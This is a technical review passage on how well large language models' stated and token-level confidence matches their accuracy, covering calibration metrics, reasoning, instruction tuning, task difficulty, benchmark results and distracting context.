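# Does model calibration hold up under distractors, long inputs, and adversarial ambiguity?

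## What is calibration, and how is a model's confidence measured?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated.

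People and programs use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, which to pass on and when to ask for help. This works only if the confidence matches how often the model is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that the models reported 88% confidence on average but got 79% of the questions right. Most such measurements use short, clean questions, and a model that is calibrated on those may not stay calibrated when the question is harder or the input is long, cluttered or unclear. Testing this requires a measure of calibration and a way to get a confidence from a language model.

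### The metrics

Take $N$ questions. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be the confidence in the model's answer, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the mean of the $y_i$, mean confidence is the mean of the $c_i$, and overconfidence is the difference:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A negative value is underconfidence. The models above had an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

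Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure. A model that is 20 points too sure on half the questions and 20 points too unsure on the rest scores a perfect zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and averaging the absolute gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

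Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins, plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. ECE is at least the absolute value of overconfidence and can be much larger.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

It mixes calibration with a different virtue, discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

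$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank its answers well even if every score is too high. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 99% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 90% confidence to the other 50, of which 20 are right. The table compares these raw scores with two alternatives for the same answers.

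| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores: 99% and 90% | 29.5 points | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.77 |
| Corrected scores: 90% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

The raw scores are badly overconfident, but the higher score still marks the answers more likely to be right, so relabelling 99% as 90% and 90% as 40% fully corrects them. Giving every answer 65% produces a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that when a model's scores collapse into a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy, and it looks excellent if that range happens to be near the accuracy. ECE is therefore weak evidence unless it is reported with a ranking measure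 or a plot of the scores.

### Two readouts, and a third

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, which gives what is called verbalized confidence. Michael and colleagues told models to return a number from 0.0 to 1.0 along with the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities if they did not add up to 1. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead includes the model's earlier answer and offers ten labelled classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Asking works with any model, even if its developers expose only text.

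The confidence ratings that models write are coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a standard sentiment dataset, and that more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. This leaves little room for confidence to change as questions get harder. Merdjanovska et al. recovered some resolution by weighting the digits the model might have written by their token probabilities.

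Researchers calculate token-level confidence from the model's probabilities, without asking the model how confident it is. Before it writes each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to 1. The confidence is then the rescaled probability of the chosen letter. Free-text answers run over several tokens, so researchers have to choose how to combine the probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. But products shrink as answers get longer, whatever their quality, so many researchers take the geometric mean, which is 0.71 for the same answer from the same model.

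A hybrid method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute $P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$ from the token probabilities of the reply.

Agreement among sampled answers is a third measure of confidence. The model answers the same question $K$ times with some randomness, and confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten answers match, confidence is 70%. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods under semantic similarity, because answers worded differently should count as the same if they mean the same. Müller and colleagues compared four methods on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, and only agreement was well calibrated. It takes $K$ times as much computation as answering once, and it can't detect consistent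 errors, since a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples gets a confidence of 100%.

### Do the two readouts measure the same thing?

When a model states "90%", it mostly isn't reporting its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the stated number through the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered trivia questions without written reasoning. The model might compute a confidence only when asked, using the question and answer, or it might compute one automatically as it finishes answering and retrieve it later.

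The evidence favours the second. When the researchers transplanted activations from the line break right after the answer to a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Cutting the link from the model's rating back to the question and answer made no more difference than a control cut. With a pared-down prompt, cutting the link to that line break changed about 21% of the ratings, against roughly 10% for the control. This effect is partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored value as the dominant route, not the only one. Token probabilities of the answer explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%.

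In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, which the first prompt did not mention, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. For token-level confidence, the difference was about zero.

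Stated confidence seems to include a willingness to commit to an answer that is partly separate from the answer's chance of being right. Kumaran tested this in four models answering without written reasoning, by removing from stated confidence everything it shared with token-level confidence. The remainder still predicted whether a model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but had no relation to correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it would still predict withholding very well in a model that withholds answers below some confidence cutoff. That may explain part of the link, but it is hard to explain Kumaran's result that way alone, provided token probability is a good proxy for the model's evidence. In the same four models, token-level confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80,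 against 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-class ratings.

### When the reasoning has already named the answer

That advantage depends on the model answering immediately. Most current models write out a chain of reasoning first, which makes token probabilities unreliable as a measure of confidence. Michael and colleagues had preregistered a plan to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but then realized that once the model has written that the answer should be C, the next "C" is almost certain to follow, so its probability measures how well the answer fits the preceding sentence.

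A little notation helps. Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for a chain of reasoning and $a$ for an answer. The probability that the model ends up at $a$ is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Reading the token probability after one finished chain gives a single term, $P(a \mid q, r)$. If a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in the other 40%, and the model then assigns 99% probability to whichever letter it reached, the token probability is 99% every time. Sampling many chains and counting the answers gives 60% for B, because it estimates the sum over all chains.

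*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on a broad knowledge test, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o it improved slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, as accuracy went up. But on the questions where reasoning left the chosen option unchanged, ECE got worse for every model, including GPT-4o.

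In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) investigated why reasoning makes confidence worse at ranking answers in models that answer questions about images. They took finished chains of reasoning, blanked out every mention of the final answer, and recomputed the probability of that answer. Their ranking measure is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. It was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The control was less clean on a visual mathematics test, where random blanking also did a lot of damage, perhaps by breaking the calculation.

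Stated confidence, by contrast, tends to be better calibrated in reasoning models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They credit habits such as trying alternatives and backtracking, which let a model revise its confidence as it reasons. Whether reasoning helps calibration therefore depends on which kind of confidence is measured.

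Reasoning also mostly improves agreement among samples as a measure of confidence. In tests by Welch and colleagues, agreement ranked answers better with reasoning on three of four datasets, but worse on a pet-breed classification task where reasoning did not improve accuracy.

### What instruction tuning does to token probabilities

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, using example dialogues and usually some form of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This tuning can ruin token-level calibration even when no reasoning is involved.

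Pretraining and training on a reward for right answers push a model's probabilities towards different values. Suppose some questions look alike to the model, with A right 70% of the time and B 30%, and let $p$ be the probability it puts on A. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, matching how often A is right. If the model instead gets one point for each right answer, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, where it puts no probability on B.

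This toy calculation agrees with the fuller theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which predicts that models trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The theory does not predict whether this calibration survives reinforcement learning. It also gives reasons to expect written reasoning to break the mechanism behind the calibration, so the good calibration of agreement that Müller and colleagues found in long reasoned answers is better than the theory would lead us to expect.

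The same researchers looked at the token probabilities of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for nearly every question, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out, apparently because they weigh several options in their reasoning. Developers don't publish their training recipes, so the cause remains a guess. Qwen3's good result may also not carry over to related models. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, which can read images, was among the models in which Welch and colleagues saw the token-level ranking fail.

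Müller and colleagues call the collapse polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. Overconfident scores can be relabelled, as in the table above, but no correction can separate identical scores. This is right in principle but probably overstates the loss. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.98 fall in the same bin on a plot, but they can still be ranked. Kumaran found token-level AUROCs of up to 0.80 in models that were all instruction-tuned. Each model needs to be checked with a ranking measure to see whether its collapsed scores are beyond repair.

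### How the asking changes the answer

Even when the model and its answer stay the same, the measured confidence depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers and stated confidences from five open models on four datasets, then recomputed the token probability of the same answers after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset when measured with the question alone, but overconfident in all 20 when measured with the original prompt.

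More surprisingly, the ranking changed too. The token score's AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, while the stated confidences' AUROC was 0.702 with both. Stated confidence therefore discriminated better than the token score with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and little came from moving the point where the answer begins.

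When the models chose a letter instead of writing free text, the prompt had far less effect on the ranking, and the readout with the better AUROC never changed. The rule for marking answers correct can also change the result. Switching to exact string match moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 under the bare question but by only 0.005 under the original prompt.

Kim and Kang asked models to rate supplied answers and found that stated confidence depends on more than whether the answer is correct. Models gave 11 points more confidence to a trivia answer in the dataset's standard spelling than to an equally correct alias, but only about 6 points more to a correct answer than to a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own answer about 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, without being told which was its own. Stated confidence in a supplied answer is therefore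 a poor substitute for stated confidence in an answer the model has just produced, and results from the two kinds of study should not be pooled.

### Four kinds of load

"Load" here means anything that makes the task more demanding than a short, clean question. The term doesn't imply a human-like limit on attention. There are four kinds of load.

- Greater difficulty: the question itself is harder. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary this while holding the type of question fixed.
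- Irrelevant or misleading material: an irrelevant passage has no bearing on the answer, such as a chemist's childhood in a question about a boiling point. A misleading passage supports a wrong answer, for instance by giving the wrong temperature. Neither is the same as an answer-option distractor, which is a plausible wrong choice listed beside the right one.
- Longer input: the model has to find what it needs in more text.
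- Ambiguity: the question has several readings with different correct answers, and does not indicate which one is meant.

All of these can change accuracy, confidence or both, and a small piece of bookkeeping keeps the two apart. Say a model answers 100 questions with a mean confidence of 90% and gets 85 right. Its overconfidence is 5 points. Now add irrelevant text to every question. Mean confidence is 91%, and 72 answers are right, so overconfidence is 19 points. Because overconfidence is just confidence minus accuracy, its change is the change in one minus the change in the other:

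$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy} = 1 - (-13) = 14 \text{ points}$$

The model's confidence barely rose, and lost accuracy accounts for 13 of the 14 points of added overconfidence. Had confidence stayed at exactly 90%, overconfidence would still have reached 18 points. Calibration can fail under load just because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. To be no worse calibrated on average than before, the model would have had to lower its confidence to 77%. The same calculation applies to an agent that predicts whether it will finish a long task.

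With 100 questions per condition, the 13-point drop in accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Small studies of load can therefore easily overstate or understate its effect.

The effect of load on calibration also depends on where the model starts. A model with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy is underconfident by 10 points. If load lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, the gap disappears and its calibration appears to improve, even though its confidence didn't respond to the load. An agent's confidence therefore needs to be checked within each level of load as well as overall. Comparing those levels is fair only if the instruction, answer format, marking rule and readout stay the same. Otherwise, a shift like the one Kim and Kang produced by rewording a prompt could be mistaken for an effect of the load.

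## Does confidence fall when tasks get harder?

Confidence falls as tasks get harder, but usually by much less than accuracy. A model that is calibrated or slightly underconfident on easy questions therefore tends to be overconfident on hard ones. This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists first described in people. Its size varies greatly between models, from some that hardly change their stated confidence to a few that lower it almost as much as their accuracy falls.

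### Six question sets

The 88% confidence and 79% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported are averages over very different tasks. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six "chat" models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). For each question set, the table shows the average across all eleven models, weighted equally.

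| Question set | Questions kept | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science trivia | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT: reading comprehension | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ: true-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT: logic puzzles | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval: age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval: rating supplied answers | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

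These rows average 80% confidence and 73% accuracy if each set counts equally, and 81% and 72% if each question does. It is unclear how Michael and colleagues got their higher pair of figures, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is 7 to 9 points in all three pairs.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But difficulty can't be the only cause, because the sets also differ in format. On the SAT questions the models spread their probability over four options, while on BoolQ they gave a single number for one answer. On HaluEval they rated answers that the prompt described as their own. About half of those answers were false by design, so accuracy was 52% for every model and doesn't really measure difficulty.

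The logic puzzles allow a better comparison, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and very hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got 96% right on average, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right, with a mean confidence of 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups and confidence by only 16. But the models may also differ in how they state confidence. Isolating the effect of difficulty requires testing the same model on easier and harder versions of the same question.

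### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval for this purpose. In a typical question, the model predicts the age at which an American man who has lived at least 25 years will die. It also gives the probability that its prediction is within a given radius (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) of the true age.

The researchers then calculate the actual probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age for each sex. Let $a$ be the age the person has already reached, $s$ the sex, $k$ the guess and $r$ the radius. If $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, then the guess is within the radius with probability

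$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Suppose, with invented death rates, that a man has reached 95 and the model guesses 96 with a radius of one year. The guess is good if he dies at 95, 96 or 97. With death rates of 25%, 28% and 30% at those ages, the probability is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.28 + 0.75 \times 0.72 \times 0.30$, or about 62%. A model that stated 80% would be overconfident by 18 points. On an ordinary question an answer is simply right or wrong, but LifeEval provides a true probability for every single answer.

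It also measures difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion. Each question has a best possible guess, and the probability that this guess falls within the radius is the highest score any model could get. Difficulty is 1 minus that ceiling. Shrinking the radius from 20 years to 1 makes a question much harder without changing its subject, wording or required knowledge. The average ceiling was 56.8%, and every model except the smallest Llama scored between 53% and 55%. Those models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, so they differ mostly in their confidence.

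LifeEval is a lenient test because the prompt includes the radius, so the model can see how hard the question is. Many hard questions in science or law look no different from easy ones.

Even so, the models' stated confidence did not change enough with difficulty. On the hardest questions, with a radius of 1 year, it averaged 34.2% while the actual probability was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest, with a radius of 20 years, it averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points.

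A straight line through these two points has a slope of $(80.5 - 34.2)/(92.0 - 9.6)$, or about 0.56:

$$\text{stated confidence} \approx 28.8 + 0.56 \times \text{actual probability}$$

with both in percent. For every point that the actual probability falls, confidence falls by just over half a point. Stated and actual values meet near 66%, with overconfidence below that and underconfidence above it. The line is only illustrative. It uses two averages over eleven models, ignores the two middle radii and assumes that the relation is straight, so 66% shouldn't be taken as a general threshold.

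The slope agrees fairly well with a separate calculation. Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. If a model's guesses stay close to the best possible, a coefficient of 0 means that its confidence falls one point for each point of added difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means that its confidence doesn't change. The average coefficient across the eleven models is 0.48, which implies that confidence falls by about 0.52 points per point of difficulty.

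But hardly any model is close to this average. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so its confidence stayed around 80% whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct one. DeepSeek-R1 had a coefficient of 0.053, so it adjusted its confidence almost fully.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Most of this variation lines up with the division into reasoning and chat models.

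| LifeEval results | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Correlation of confidence with actual probability | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The two groups' guesses were about equally accurate, but the reasoning models estimated their own accuracy much better. The comparison can't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

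The prompt told every model to reason before it answered, so this does not compare reasoning with no reasoning. The groups also differ in age, size and training. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model here, yet its hard-easy coefficient was 0.19, in line with the reasoning group. A cleaner experiment would hold the model fixed and vary only the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues came closer to this by pairing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts.

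Another problem is that the life tables are public, and some models seem to have memorized them. A model that remembers the death rates can simply add them up, which tests recall and arithmetic more than judgement about its own guess. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the tested models, look for signs of this in all 8,261 responses. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. It found none for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

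When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without any such evidence, the groups still differed, with an ECE of 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. However, this left only 35 to 45 responses for each of the three models that had relied most on the tables. The best remaining evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had 692 responses left and a coefficient of 0.18, compared with 731 responses and a coefficient of 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3, from the same developer. So memorized tables probably don't explain the whole difference, though Haiku is also an older and smaller model.

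The advantage was less consistent outside LifeEval. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the supplied answers was 96%, the highest of all eleven models, but only 52% of those answers were right. On the logic puzzles, the two Claude Sonnet models stated 71% and 81% confidence but got fewer than half the answers right. o3 was underconfident on the SAT questions, with 76% confidence and 98% accuracy. A model may therefore adjust its confidence well when the prompt states the difficulty but still misjudge the difficulty of other tasks.

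### School subjects and rare programming languages

Exam questions are closer to ordinary use because the model has to judge their difficulty itself. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. When GPT-4o stated its confidence along with each chemistry answer, its accuracy fell from 79% at high-school level to 59% at college level and 35% at expert level, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 12.5 to 31.1 and then 48.5 points.

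If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, GPT-4o's confidence in chemistry fell by 8 points, from about 92% at high-school level to 84% at expert level, while its accuracy fell by 44 points. By the same calculation, confidence fell by about 6 points for each of the other two models, while accuracy fell by 27 points for Claude and 36 for Llama. Confidence responded much less than it did on average in LifeEval. The expert questions come from a different dataset, so difficulty is not the only change, but the source alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

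School-level labels are a poor guide to how difficult questions are for a model. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate in college biology than in high-school biology, and Claude did better in college physics than in high-school physics. Studies that sort questions by school level can miss a real effect of difficulty on confidence, or find one where none exists, unless they also report accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tried asking for confidence before answers. They showed the models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then collected the answers with a separate prompt. For GPT-4o on expert chemistry, this reduced ECE from 48.5 to 16.1 points. But Llama's ECE in college biology, where it was 90% accurate, rose from 1.4 to 17.1. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. The other two models mostly became less confident at every difficulty level,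 which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. Confidence also changed when the researchers told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman, although accuracy stayed about the same.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves more. The study's plots of stated confidence against accuracy show the most overconfidence in rarer languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, where the models also did worst. The models were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o.

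The study's plots are reasonable evidence that confidence doesn't fall enough in unfamiliar languages, but its correlations add little to them. Besides asking models for a confidence score, the researchers asked which of two questions they were more confident about, and turned these choices into ratings as chess federations do with game results. The main correlations use the difference between these two kinds of confidence, not overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy), and that difference was larger where performance was better. The study also reports the same correlation of 0.775, with the same tiny p-value, for 37 languages and for six models. Six models are far too few to produce that p-value, so at least one of the results must be a mistake.

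### Effort, ability and token probabilities

Perhaps "How confident are you?" is a bad question to ask a model. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, answer questions from 38 tasks. The models also rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The researchers divided the tasks into a standard set and a hard set. The six main models got between 27% and 52% right on the hard set.

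Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the hard tasks, replacing confidence with whichever rating worked best raised AUROC by 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, since choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results will nearly always give some improvement. But effort was repeatedly the best predictor, especially on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Confidence and ability were more useful for factual recall, which makes sense because a model can fail to recall a fact without any sign of effort.

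Effort ratings also looked better calibrated than confidence ratings. On standard tasks, confidence became better calibrated as models got larger, but on hard tasks it remained much worse calibrated than effort, even in large models. This result needs more caution than the ranking because the researchers had to convert effort ratings into probabilities to compare them, and an effort rating of 4 out of 10 does not mean a 60% chance of success. Part of the advantage may just come from the converted effort ratings being lower, which helps whenever most answers are wrong.

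Some models made little use of their own ratings. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions, Claude's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 32%, and to 39% if it first reflected on the effort required. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% in every condition, even though its ratings before the task helped predict which answers would be wrong.

Token-level confidence also falls too little as tasks get harder. Müller and colleagues found substantially higher ECE on multi-step mathematics and expert science questions than on factual recall. Higher ECE on harder tasks is almost inevitable in the many instruction-tuned models that put nearly all their token probability on one option, because their ECE rises about as fast as their accuracy falls.

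Token probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than stated confidence, though. Xu and colleagues measured both in Llama-3-70B on the same chemistry questions. From high-school to expert level, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 11.5 to 28.6 points for token probabilities and from 20.7 to 50.7 for stated confidence.

Agreement among sampled answers, the only measure that Müller and colleagues found to be well calibrated, did fall as the questions got harder, with more varied answers on the hardest datasets. The spread of a model's answers can therefore reflect its uncertainty on hard questions even if its stated confidence and token probabilities do not.

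### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models have overtaken nearly all the models discussed above. The longest-running public record of frontier models' calibration is the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by academics and other experts. Each model states a confidence with its answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. RMS calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more and the result is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins.

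The RMS error is also never smaller than the absolute value of overconfidence, so adding it to accuracy gives an upper limit on a model's mean confidence, shown in the last column below. The model names and scores are from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's results as of May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error (points) | Mean confidence at most |
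|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

Calibration error is much lower in the better models, but they aren't necessarily more cautious. Between Nova Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rises by 32 points and calibration error falls by 33, which is about what would happen if both models stated the same confidence and Opus answered more questions correctly. The limits in the last column show no downward trend.

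At least one model is an exception. The second-placed model on the current leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the board. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has nearly the same accuracy but an error of 51, and the leader has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. The second-placed model's mean confidence can't be above 67%, so it must report lower confidence than most of the others.

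Calibration has also improved unevenly. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) noted that these two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. By August 2025, the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* included a model with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34. Most of the far more accurate models from 2026 have larger calibration errors.

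The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence. Its organizers accepted short-answer questions only if several leading models of the time got them wrong, which favours questions that models tend to answer confidently but incorrectly. Some of the official answers are also wrong, so a model that is confident and right can be counted as confident and wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could have wrong official answers, according to a February 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. When experts checked and repaired the questions, the accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on average. An adjustment of that size would shrink the gaps above but leave most of them large.

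A single hard exam can't measure how much confidence falls with difficulty, because it has no easy questions for comparison. *Beyond Confidence* provides the closest evidence for recent models. It compares standard and hard tasks, and also finds that confidence stayed too high on the hard ones. Overconfidence on hard questions has therefore persisted into 2026, but a LifeEval-style slope for the newest models is missing.

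Even the calibration error is hard to find for the latest models. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 46.1% accuracy and no calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on a refined subset of 1,000 questions from the exam, but the results for that subset include only accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a model can't be overconfident by more than 20 points, even if it is certain of every answer. Measuring whether such a model lowers its confidence enough will require harder questions.

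## What do irrelevant and misleading passages do to confidence?

Unhelpful text beside a question can also make it harder, even if the question's wording stays the same. Such text is routine in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Some of those passages will be off topic or wrong.

Irrelevant passages usually reduce accuracy somewhat, while stated confidence stays level or rises a little. Misleading passages are far worse for calibration, because accuracy collapses and confidence hardly changes. Models do become less confident when the passages plainly contain no answer, but their confidence drops much less when the passages contain a wrong answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards.

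### Answer options are not noise

One experiment seems to show that distractors improve calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models 4,326 short factual questions, first alone and then with four answer options, one correct and three plausible but wrong. Chhikara calls the second version the distractor setting. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

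This effect comes from the multiple-choice format and has little to do with noise. The options put the answer in the input, so the model only has to recognize it instead of recalling it, and even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A test of robustness to noise has to add useless material and change nothing else.

As with the exam scores above, adding a model's expected calibration error (ECE) to its accuracy gives an upper limit on its mean confidence. Mean confidence is probably close to that limit when ECE is large. The last two columns give the limit for each model.

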